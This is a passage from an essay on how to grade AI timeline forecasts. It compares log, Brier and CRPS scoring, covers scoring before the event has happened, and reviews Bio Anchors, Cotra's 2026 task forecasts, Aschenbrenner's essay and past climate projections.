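- The **log score** is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gave it 100% pays nothing, someone who gave it 50% pays one bit, and each further halving costs another bit.
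- The **Brier score** for a yes-or-no question is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability of yes, and *o* is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if it was no. Every figure is half what Chang and colleagues' version would give, so saying 50% always costs 0.25.
- The **continuous ranked probability score**, or CRPS, is ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *H*(*t*))² d*t*. *F*(*t*) is the forecast chance that the event happens by time *t*, and *H*(*t*) is 0 before the event happens and 1 afterwards. In words, it is the Brier score for "will it happen by this date?", added up over every possible date. The result is in years.

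### Three forecasters and a quiet year

In January 2025 three invented forecasters consider the same AI milestone. Their forecasts and log penalties look like this:

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens by the end of 2026 | 30% | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that it happens in 2027 | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| Penalty at the end of 2026 if nothing has happened | 0.51 bits | 0.07 bits | 0.01 bits |
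| Final penalty if it happens in 2027 | 2.32 bits | 4.64 bits | 6.64 bits |

At the end of 2026 the milestone hasn't arrived. Early had given that outcome a 70% chance, Middle 95% and Late 99%. These numbers are the **likelihoods**, and the penalties are calculated from them. Late has the smallest penalty, but it is only half a bit ahead of Early, which is less than half the penalty Greenblatt estimated for Amodei's missed deadline.

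Then the milestone arrives in 2027. The likelihoods become 0.20, 0.04 and 0.01, which reverses the ranking and puts Early 2.3 bits ahead of Middle and 4.3 bits ahead of Late. The new penalties replace the old ones because Early's 20% for 2027 already includes the 70% chance that the milestone would not arrive by the end of 2026.

The Brier score shows the same reversal. On "by the end of 2026", Early's penalty is 0.09 and the others' are almost zero. On "by the end of 2027", the three had given 50%, 9% and 2%, so their penalties are 0.25, 0.83 and 0.96. Adding each forecaster's two penalties gives a rough CRPS up to that date, and Early's is much the lowest.

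The likelihoods also show how far a reader should change their mind. By Bayes' theorem, someone who trusted the three forecasters equally in January 2025 should trust them 26.5%, 36% and 37.5% after the quiet year. The quiet year is therefore only weak evidence against Early. After the event in 2027, the figures become 80%, 16% and 4%.

This scoring does not favour people who predict early dates. Early loses little in each year when nothing happens and gains a lot when something does, but if Late is right, the gains are rare and the small losses add up. Late's probabilities give a 98% chance that nothing happens by the end of 2027, in which case Early scores almost a full bit worse than Late. If those probabilities are correct, Early scores about 0.86 bits worse on average over all the outcomes.

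Some people object to giving forecasters who predicted late dates any credit for also assigning a small probability to earlier ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this complaint about the funder Open Philanthropy, whose best-known estimate, Bio Anchors, had a median about thirty years away. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he wrote that it was not "exculpatory" for Open Philanthropy to have also conceded a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compared this to an expert on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink within the week.

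If AGI arrives by 2036, a forecaster who said 10% scores two bits lower than one who said 40%. That is a real loss, but far smaller than comparing their medians might suggest. Yudkowsky's main concern was who had controlled the funding and what they had promoted. A scoring rule can't settle that, because an organisation can hold a reasonable probability and still act as if it were zero.

### Credit for near misses

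Suppose a milestone arrives in 2030. One forecaster had put 80% on 2029, 10% on 2030 and 10% on 2031. Another had put 10% on 2030 and 90% on 2050. Both gave the correct year 10%, so the log score penalizes both by 3.3 bits, even though the first forecaster put the rest of the probability on the years right next to it.

CRPS scores the two forecasters differently. With one deadline per year, the first gets a penalty of 0.65 years and the second gets 16.2 years. *Scoring Rules*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, makes the same point with two forecasts of the number of goals in a soccer match.

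The log score and CRPS differ most when a forecaster names one year with certainty. If they said 2029 and the event comes in 2030, they gave the right year a probability of zero, so their log penalty is infinite, as it would be if they had said 2090. Under CRPS, the forecast's cumulative probability jumps from 0 to 1 in 2029, and the outcome jumps from 0 to 1 in 2030. These curves differ by 1 for one year and agree everywhere else, so the penalty is one year, and the CRPS of any single-date forecast is its error in years.

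This is a more disciplined form of the defence that a forecast was only off on timing. The forecaster gets some credit for being close, but a formula set in advance determines how much.

Statisticians disagree about whether a forecast should get credit for a near miss. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that a scientist's final conclusions should be judged only by the probability they gave to a small interval around the true value. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable and point out that atmospheric scientists have argued the opposite. For AI dates, the log score is better for deciding whose view of the world to believe, because it corresponds directly to Bayes' theorem. But CRPS is better for judging how well a plan based on the forecast would have worked, since a government that got ready for 2029 is mostly ready for 2030.

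The two rules also treat modal and median dates differently. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with the R package scoringRules*, plot both scores for a skewed forecast. The log score is best when the event lands on the mode, and CRPS is best when it lands on the median. The invented forecaster from the first section, with a modal date in year 2 and a median in year 4, would therefore get the best log score if the event happened in year 2 and the best CRPS if it happened in year 4. Under either rule, missing the modal date doesn't by itself make a forecast a failure, which is relevant to the dispute over the year in *AI 2027*'s title.

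The log score has its own weakness: it penalizes extreme confidence harshly. According to Metaculus, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the score very little if the forecaster is right and worsens it greatly if he is wrong. Metaculus therefore adds a small amount of probability to every possible date, so that no penalty is infinite.

### Scoring before the event has happened

Weather forecasters often have to grade a forecast of *when* something will happen before it has happened. For example, a river may still be below flood level when a seven-day forecast runs out. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) explains how to do this. For the log score, the grader uses the forecast probability that the event would not have happened by the cut-off, as in the 2026 row of the table above. For CRPS, the grader stops adding at the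 cut-off. Both methods work even if the forecaster thinks the event may never happen.

Grading only the events that have already occurred can rank a worse forecaster first, because it favors people who predict early dates. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products that fail after six months on average, and five forecasters who predict when. The best forecaster, Hannah, uses all her information correctly. Penny has the same information but expects failures too soon. After four months about 21% of the products had failed, and on those alone Penny scored 0.24 months against Hannah's 0.32, where lower is better. When Taggart and colleagues included every product and stopped the CRPS at six months, Hannah scored 0.23 and Penny 0.28.

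A list of AI breakthroughs that have already happened would also make forecasters who predicted early dates look more accurate than they are, while a list of expired deadlines, such as the AI Forecast Ledger, makes them look less accurate.

Even a correct early score can change. In the same simulation, Omar knows more than Muli but expects failures too late. He scores better than Muli with a cut-off at six months but worse with one at twelve. An early score covers only the period up to the cut-off, so a forecaster with a good record on AI in 2025 and 2026 may still have made poor forecasts for the 2030s.

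Forecasters who publish only a summary of their beliefs, such as a median or average date, are harder to grade early. A grader can score a median at the cut-off, but in 2026 medians of 2040 and 2060 get the same score because both dates are still in the future. Taggart and colleagues prove that there is no sound way to score an average date before the event has happened. Two forecasters can agree about everything up to the cut-off and still have different averages because they expect different things afterwards.

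The tournament that produced the 2060 median tried another approach to distant dates, reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to think carefully now, but it can't detect an error that everyone shares.

### Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, published forecasts about ten tasks on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. In a second Planned Obsolescence (2026) post, she reviewed the status of the forecasts as of 13 August.

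| Area | Task at about 80% | In August | Task at about 20% | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a four-minute film with a fairly coherent plot | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
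| Making games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the trashiest on sale | Probably done | Make a long text game or visual novel as good as a named favourite | Not done |
| Maths | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

Her post calls a task "falsified" once AI has done it, which is confusing when she expected AI to do it. Pokémon and the Olympiad problem count in her favour.

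By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof checkers had confirmed them. But several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't yet explain their results well enough to produce the maths paper on their own. She felt the task had been "beaten in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. The date criterion goes by the wording, though, and the task was to "write" a paper.

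The birthday party was unclear for a different reason. Cotra suspected that an AI agent could organise one if someone put enough work into the set-up and spent more than a child's party is worth. A January footnote partly dealt with this by allowing the AI roughly what you would pay a person for the same job, but it left open how much human help with the set-up was acceptable. Fable and Sol, two AI models that helped her with the scoring, gave different answers on whether it had happened, and she leaned towards Sol's "probably not".

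Cotra's score depends heavily on these two rulings. Assuming the visual novel counts as done and nothing else changes before 31 December, her average Brier score is 0.10 if the party counts as done and the paper doesn't, 0.22 if the paper counts and the party doesn't, and 0.16 if both or neither count. Someone who said 50% for everything would get 0.25, so she could beat that score easily or only barely, depending on the rulings. To her credit, Cotra leaned towards the reading that gives her 0.22.

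The wording of the Slay the Spire 2 task also changed. In January the standard was a top player's win rate, and in August it was the win rate of a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is easier to reach. The change didn't affect the result this time, because the agents she found had won six of ten runs on the lowest difficulty and none of 21 on a harder one. It could have in a closer case, so a grader should always use the original text.

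August was also too early for a fair total. A task can be settled as a yes on any day of the year but as a no only on 31 December, so anyone who graded only Cotra's settled tasks in August would have found almost all yeses. Metaculus has the same problem with questions such as whether someone new will walk on the Moon before 2030, which only a yes can settle early. Its scores therefore count the whole planned period, even if the answer comes sooner.

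### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Many AI forecasts come with a condition, usually that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Cotra ended her August post by welcoming efforts to make such a slowdown possible. If a forecaster says "40% by the end of 2028, provided there is no deliberate slowdown", and governments then impose one in 2027, the forecast is void, like a bet on a cancelled match.

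This could become the ready excuse that Gardner and Tetlock expected unless the grader has a precise definition of the condition before the outcome is known. "Excessive regulation" is too vague, but "a law that bars the leading companies from training larger models for at least six months" would do. Somebody other than the forecaster should decide whether the condition failed, and the scorecard should show how many of each person's forecasts have been voided.

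It also helps to ask for the probability of the condition and score that too. Suppose the forecaster above gives a 10% chance to a slowdown before the end of 2028. If one happens, his forecast about AI is void, but he still gets a penalty of 3.3 bits for thinking a slowdown unlikely. If there is no slowdown and the milestone doesn't arrive, his penalty is 0.15 bits for the slowdown forecast and 0.74 for the milestone forecast. He could avoid the 3.3 bits by giving slowdowns a high probability, but then his penalty would be larger whenever there wasn't one.

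A grader might also keep and score the part of the forecast that covers the time before the slowdown. If development ran normally until June 2027, the forecaster can still be wrong about anything up to then. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for cases like this, where observation stops before the event. Their main application is medicine, where follow-up may end before a patient falls ill.

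Their method assumes that the time when observation stops gives no further information about how close the event was. That may be true when a study ends on a planned date, but it is probably false for AI, because governments are most likely to slow development when something dangerous seems near. If a forecaster expected the milestone in late 2027, the slowdown might have come in June because he was right that it was near. The partial score would still count the months before the slowdown against him. That score is still worth publishing, but separately from the scores of forecasts whose conditions held.

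### What one forecast shows about calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. One forecast can't show this, because a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If someone gives an event a 30% chance, for example, neither outcome would be surprising.

It can still favour one forecaster over another, as it did with Early and Late. Jordan and colleagues stress that scoring rules are for comparing forecasts, and that checking whether a forecast is sound in itself takes other tools. Still, a very large penalty is a warning sign. When something happens that a forecaster gave a 1% chance, they may have been unlucky, but the better guess is usually that their view of the subject was badly wrong.

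Small probabilities are especially hard to check. Cotra gave a 0.5% chance to an unrecoverable loss of control over AI by the end of 2026. If it doesn't happen, she beats somebody who said 5% by only 0.07 bits. She would need about fifteen questions like that, all without the event happening, to get one bit ahead.

Even five forecasts are too few to show whether someone is well calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated person gives each of five independent tasks an 80% chance, three or fewer will be achieved about 26% of the time. If an overconfident person gives 80% to five independent tasks that really have a 50% chance, at least four will be achieved about 19% of the time. Cotra's ten tasks aren't independent, because a better general model makes most of them easier at once. She judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with maths furthest ahead.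 A single mistake about the pace of AI could explain her errors on several tasks. Metaculus gives closely related questions less weight in its tournaments for this reason.

Larger samples help, such as the 421 people in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, who all answered the same set of questions about 2025. But even with that many forecasters, one year of short-term questions didn't separate those who expected human-level AI by 2030 from those who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the two groups did about equally well.

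A longer record can at least show whether forecasters tend to predict dates that are too early or too late. Levermore (2023) graded the dates that AI experts gave in a 2016 survey for narrow milestones, such as an AI learning to do a particular task. By his count, the experts had expected nine of the milestones to have happened by the time he graded them, and ten had. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Multiplying all their waiting times by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29.

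## The case for grading the model of progress

Levermore's scores measure how accurate the experts' dates were, but they can't explain why individual dates were wrong. People who favour the model criterion think the reason for a miss matters more than its size. They see a date as the output of a calculation with several inputs, so one bad input can make the date wrong even if the forecaster's account of what drives progress is sound. Other people can still reuse that account.

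Suppose a driver expects a 300-mile trip to take six hours because she plans to average 50 miles an hour. The roads are clear, so she averages 75 and arrives in four hours. Her estimate was two hours too long, but she had the right distance and now has a better figure for the speed, so she can predict the trip home. A passenger who guessed four hours for no particular reason would do better if forecasts were judged by their dates, but his guess gives no basis for predicting the next trip.

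Grading the model also lets people start early. AGI may not arrive for decades, and a grader learns little from its absence. But the computing power that companies use to train AI changes every year, so a forecaster who says it will triple annually can be proved wrong within a year.

### How Bio Anchors produced a date

The best-known test of this view is the report by Ajeya Cotra that Yudkowsky complained about. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked her to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her 169-page report, usually called Bio Anchors, treats computing power as the main bottleneck, according to Epoch AI's guide to it. Cotra asked how much computing it would take to train such an AI and when somebody could afford that much.

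Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology, which she called anchors. She measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train. Her more moderate anchors start from the computing power of the human brain. From that, she estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI of that size, which depends on whether it has to learn tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years. Her most extreme anchor adds up the computation in the brains of all the animals in evolutionary history. She gave each anchor a weight and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. The middle of the resulting range was roughly a trillion times the computation used to train GPT-3.

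To work out when somebody could afford that, she needed three more inputs, which Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, sets out:

- *Hardware prices.* The cost of a given amount of computing would halve about every 2.5 years.
- *Spending.* The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Spending would then double about every two years until 2040, and more slowly as it approached 1% of the largest economy's output.
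- *Algorithmic progress.* Better methods would halve the computing needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years.

Together these give the effective compute a developer could afford in any year. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by then is the share of Cotra's range below that amount. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), her model gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

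The date depends heavily on the inputs. In the tournament that produced the 2060 median, superforecasters had answered questions close to Cotra's last three inputs. They expected hardware prices to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double only every 8.4 years. When Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model and left the training requirement unchanged, its median moved to about 2090.

The superforecasters' version looks worse than Cotra's if you grade only the dates, but it is more useful to compare the two input by input. The superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, and someone had already spent more by 2023. Cotra was also closer on hardware prices. But the superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than she did, halving the compute needed every 1.6 years, although their question was only about image recognition.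 Someone building a new model in 2023 would have done best to use Cotra's forecast for hardware prices and the superforecasters' for algorithms.

### What went wrong in Bio Anchors

Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model in 2023. Open Philanthropy's report on it assumes that AGI will come from improving and scaling up current methods. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes two major changes from Bio Anchors. First, algorithms and hardware improve faster as people spend more on research, instead of improving at a steady rate. Second, AI systems that can do part of that research speed up the rest. These changes moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043, according to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

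In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's later measurements, and Alexander also applied the results to Cotra's report. The expected figure for physical compute in this table follows from the other two.

| | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in physical compute | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
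| Yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |
| Time to cross twelve orders of magnitude | 22 years | 12 years |

The last row is twelve divided by the base-10 logarithm of the growth rate. Growth of 3.6 times a year adds 0.56 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and growth of 10.7 times adds 1.03. Starting from 2020, the gap closes in about 2042 at the expected rate and about 2032 at the measured one. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow as spending approached its limit.

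Most of the error came from algorithms. Correcting only the figure for algorithms, and leaving physical compute at 2.8, reduces the 22 years to 13. Mistakes about the training requirement matter much less. If AGI needs ten times as much computing as Cotra thought, it would arrive less than two years later at her growth rate. This is why her strangest anchors distorted the estimate so little. Alexander notes that removing all but the most plausible one, a human-sized brain that handles tasks of hours to days, barely changes the estimate.

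Cotra had taken her figure for algorithmic progress mainly from a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image recognition program from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 68% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, partly because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at transformative AI. Later research suggested adjusting the rate upward instead, because measured progress is much slower on easy tasks, where people have already found most of the savings, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

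Her adjustment contributed less to the error than the paper did. Even with the unadjusted 68%, the gap would have taken about 18 years to cross, which was still much too long.

### Grading the critics

Bio Anchors had several prominent critics, and some of them reached better conclusions than their arguments deserved.

Yudkowsky replied to Cotra in 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, mostly written as a dialogue. It opens in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected strong AI for about 2010 in his book *Mind Children*. Yudkowsky thought comparisons with biology were of very little use for predicting when AI would arrive, and he expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant.

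Yudkowsky's conclusion, that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra expected, has held up well. He rarely gave numbers, which people still argue about, though he once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously. His argument about new methods has held up less well. Alexander judged in February 2026 that progress had come mostly from scaling, roughly as Cotra assumed. The nearest thing to a new paradigm came in 2024, with models that reason at length before they answer. Alexander considers that too small a change to count as one, while others reply that getting more out of a model without a bigger training run is exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky meant.

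But Yudkowsky thought that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, somebody would find a better method first. So AI would come early either because deep learning paid off quickly or because something replaced it. A forecaster who argues this way can be right about the date for a reason he thought less likely.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors, for all its detail, rested on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper at a steady rate, someone can eventually afford almost any amount of it. Moore's law was the wrong input to worry about, since transformative AI seems likely to arrive before Moore's law ends. But nostalgebraist's broader point was that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses, and the post mentioned Cotra's algorithm figure as another example. The complaint that she "spent time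 on the wrong things" has held up very well.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, comes out best. He predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra thought, though he had two more years of data. He also said that her model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain inputs. As the table above shows, if Cotra had let algorithmic efficiency grow by anything from 1.3 to 3 times a year, the time to cross the gap would have ranged from 22 years down to 13, and she would have given early dates much more probability. Instead, her model gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as the median forecast of 2026.

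### Situational Awareness, by driver and by headline

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" because physical compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and algorithmic efficiency by another half. That is a little over three times a year each and ten times together, very close to Epoch AI's measurements of 3.6 for compute, 3.0 for efficiency and 10.7 for both. Aschenbrenner got these growth rates right, though his forecast was easier than Cotra's because he had four more years of data.

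A year after Aschenbrenner's essay was published, Nathan Delisle checked each of its drivers of progress separately. He found the pace "roughly supported", with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. Since the trend is tenfold growth a year, those models were at most about six months early or late. Investment has grown faster than Aschenbrenner projected.

The headline claims are more mixed. Of the eight predictions on a mid-2026 scorecard, three were graded as on track, one as wrong, and four as open or too early to grade. Two of the three on track are about the drivers, effective compute and investment. The third is that AI would outperform college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026. The prediction of AGI by 2027 is among the open ones, and it had 18 months left when the scorecard came out.

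Aschenbrenner's wrong prediction was that open-source AI would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret algorithms. By mid-2026 the best open Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, were about three to six months behind the leading proprietary ones and much cheaper. That is a small lead, though his defenders can point out that the very best models are still proprietary. He wanted the US to guard its AI companies like military secrets because he expected secrecy to keep rivals well behind.

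Changing a growth rate would not repair that claim, which belongs to a different part of his account, about how ideas spread between companies and countries. That part failed, while the part about computing did well. The essay would have served an investor well in predicting demand for data centres, but it would have misled a government trying to predict how far behind China would be. A grader should therefore mark each part of a forecaster's account separately, so that being right about effective compute doesn't earn the forecaster undeserved credit for the geopolitics.

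### Blaming the miss on an input

The main objection to grading the model of progress is that a forecast can never fail. If a date is calculated from five inputs, a forecaster can explain any miss by changing one of them. Had AGI arrived in 2025, a defender of Bio Anchors could have said that effective compute must have grown by a factor of about 250 a year. If AGI has still not arrived by 2070, they could say that the factor must have been below 1.8. Forecasters who say they were only off on timing at least admit that their own judgement made the date wrong, whereas those who use this defence attribute the error to an input.

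Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher of science, worked on the same problem in physics. Scientists almost never give up a good theory because of one failed prediction. They protect what Lakatos called its hard core by changing the assumptions around it, and he thought this was often reasonable. When Uranus departed from the orbit calculated from Newton's laws, astronomers kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet. They calculated where it should be and found Neptune. Later they tried to explain Mercury's odd orbit by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it.

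For Lakatos, a research programme is *progressive* if its repairs lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and *degenerating* if they only explain past failures. Proposing Neptune was a progressive repair, while proposing Vulcan turned out to be a degenerating one, though nobody could have known that before looking for the planet.

According to *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a summary of the American psychologist Paul Meehl's 1990 paper of the same name, a theory deserves such a repair only if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. The repair should also leave the theory's core unchanged, follow from that core and produce new predictions. "AI will keep improving" is the kind of prediction Meehl had complained about since the 1960s. He objected that psychologists mostly predicted only that two groups would differ, which nearly always comes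 true with enough data.

Bio Anchors did better than that. In 2020 it was unusual to expect AI to advance mainly through enormous increases in spending on computing, and Cotra put numbers on the increase. Alexander judges that she and Davidson came close on the growth of spending and the fall in hardware prices, and roughly foresaw the boom in data centres. Her exact figures deserve less credit. In 2022 she lowered her estimate of the chance of a billion-dollar training run by 2025, and Hadshar found that the most expensive run as of 2023 had cost less than $100 million. Still, by Meehl's standard, the model's successes justified revising it at least once instead of abandoning it.

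### Checks on the excuse

The quality of the repair depends partly on where the new number comes from. A defender who works backwards from the right date to the growth rate that would have produced it has learned nothing. Epoch AI estimated algorithmic progress from the performance of real models. In December 2022 it published an early estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months, long before anyone used that figure to explain Bio Anchors' error. Algorithmic progress is hard to measure, and some critics think Epoch's method overstates it, but nobody chose the number to defend Cotra's forecast.

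It is also much better for a forecaster to name the weak input in advance than to discover it afterwards. Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other part of the model. But, as Hadshar points out, she also described her hardware prices as the least robust numbers in the report, and those turned out fairly well. A forecaster who calls half her inputs weak will probably have warned about the one that fails. The warning was also easy to overlook. One reply in Alexander's 2022 review to people who expected new methods is that Cotra's model already included algorithmic progress. It did, but the figure it used was far too low.

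The number of inputs that have to change also matters. In the twelve-orders example, one correction removes most of the error, which is a good sign. Davidson's model needs more than one correction. Crox's updated version puts full automation of the economy in about 2030 instead of 2040. Alexander credits this to Epoch's measurements, but the measured growth rates alone only bring the date forward to late 2034.

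The rest comes from another change, Crox's estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Crox admitted that this was hard to ground in evidence and that anything from 1% to 10% was plausible. In Davidson's model, an AI's distance from full automation depends on how much it can already automate, so the estimate cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², a factor of 5,000. With both changes, the central scenario reaches full automation in about 2028. The 2030 figure is an average that also includes faster and slower scenarios.

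To get from 2034 to 2030, Crox had to shorten the distance as well as change the speed, using a guess for the distance instead of a measurement. This considerably weakens the defence from Cotra's admirers, who say that she had the distance right and only the speed wrong, like the driver in the example.

Some readers of Alexander's post-mortem suspected that Cotra had unintentionally settled on a date that would sound reasonable to her colleagues. If so, a better figure for algorithmic progress would have led her to adjust something else. They pointed out that when she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she made about five changes that all shortened her timeline, and none was a simple increase in algorithmic progress. Alexander replied that she had very little choice about the figure that made her forecast wrong, since she had found only two studies. He added that even if she had rounded the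 result up, her date would still have been far too late.

Alexander's reply is convincing on algorithms but less so on the rest of the report. He acknowledges that her smaller errors all pushed in the same direction. With four inputs, that would happen by chance about one time in eight, so it is only a mild reason for suspicion.

The last check, which comes from Lakatos, is whether the repaired model makes new predictions that could fail. Crox's repaired model predicts, in its central scenario, that AI can automate about 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and nearly all by the end of 2028. If nothing like that has happened by the end of 2028 and somebody responds by changing another input, Davidson's model will be degenerating in Lakatos's sense. The same test applies to the AI Futures Model, a later model built on some of the same ideas.

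Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, defended Bio Anchors differently. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but still found the method useful for setting limits on when AI might arrive. He wrote this well before anyone could check the date, so he wasn't making excuses for a missed forecast. On this reading, AGI in 2032 wouldn't refute a report whose main point was that it would probably come this century. But the report then earns no credit as a guide to the decade, which people deciding where to spend money in 2021 needed to know.

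### How climate scientists grade old projections

Climate scientists have faced the same argument for decades. A projection of global warming depends on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, which is a matter of physics, and on how much people will emit, which is mostly a matter of economics and politics. When a projection misses, its defenders blame the emissions assumptions, and its critics call that an excuse.

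*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, a 2020 paper by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, graded 17 old projections, the earliest from 1970, in two ways. It first compared projected and actual warming over time, and found 10 of the 17 consistent with observations. The number rose to 14 when it compared warming per unit of *forcing*, the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate.

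The most famous case is James Hansen's 1988 model, which he presented to the US Congress. The scenario he considered most plausible overestimated warming by about 54% and the growth in forcing by 27%. When Hausfather and colleagues corrected for the forcing error, the projection was consistent with observations. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 still leaves roughly 20% too much warming per unit of forcing. That is within the uncertainty of the comparison, but it means the forcing error explains only part of the excess warming.

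Allowing for forcing doesn't always help. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change.

| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, high emissions | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, most plausible | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Mitchell 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

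Mitchell's projection looks excellent because two errors cancelled. Like several others from the 1970s, it ignored the time that the oceans take to absorb heat, which gave too much warming for a given amount of forcing. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which gave too little forcing. AI forecasts can come out right in the same way. Someone who thought in 2020 that AGI was 6.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute away, and that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, would have predicted 2032. So would someone who thought AGI was 12 orders of magnitude away and that effective compute would grow by a factor of 10.7 a year.

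The best argument for publishing both grades is that grading the model changed which projections passed without raising the average skill. When Hausfather and colleagues allowed for forcing, five projections that had failed on warming over time passed, and Mitchell's went from a pass to a fail. If grading the model were just lenient to forecasters, the average skill would have gone up.

The comparison with AI is limited by a difference in who forecasts the inputs. McKitrick (2020), a critic of climate models, accepts the same division into two parts and notes that emissions forecasts come from outside the climate model, so climate scientists can fairly say they weren't responsible for predicting China's coal use. Cotra was responsible for predicting algorithmic progress, because Open Philanthropy had asked her for a date and she forecast every input herself. Her median therefore gets no allowance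 for the bad input when it is judged by its date.

Cotra can ask for a separate grade on the distance, meaning how much effective compute had to grow to reach AGI. In AI, the equivalent of warming per unit of forcing is how much more capable AI becomes with each order of magnitude of effective compute. Hardly anyone has graded Bio Anchors on this, and the praise for its premises is mostly about growth rates. At the measured rate, effective compute grew by a factor of about 1.5 million between 2020 and 2026, or 6.2 orders of magnitude, which put AI roughly halfway across the distance Cotra estimated. If AGI arrives in 2028, after about eight orders, her anchors will have been too high by a factor of about 10,000, and faster algorithmic progress won't fully explain the early date. If it arrives around 2032, she had the distance about right. If it hasn't arrived by 2036, after more than sixteen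 orders, then either the anchors were much too low or effective compute was the wrong thing to measure.

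## The case for grading the direction of a forecast

Nobody can grade Cotra's estimate of the distance to AGI until AGI arrives, but people can already ask whether she was right to expect it sooner than most AI researchers did. Some think that question matters more. They argue that when expert opinion is far off, the people worth listening to are those who saw which way it was wrong. Governments, universities and investors plan around the prevailing expectation, so someone who warns them that the expected date is decades too late helps them, even if his own date is off by several years.

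The arithmetic supports grading forecasts by direction, at least when the experts are badly wrong. Suppose the experts expect an event in year *b* and it happens in year *x*. Another forecaster is closer than they are if his date falls between *b* and 2*x* − *b*. If the experts said 2054 and the event came in 2026, that range runs from 1998 to 2054. Anyone in 2024 who predicted an earlier date than the experts did was therefore closer, even if he expected the event that same year.

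If the experts are nearly right, the range is narrow, and a forecaster can easily be on the correct side of their forecast and still be less accurate than they are.

### A maths problem expected to last until 2054

In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences were asked in a survey when AI would solve a famous unsolved maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

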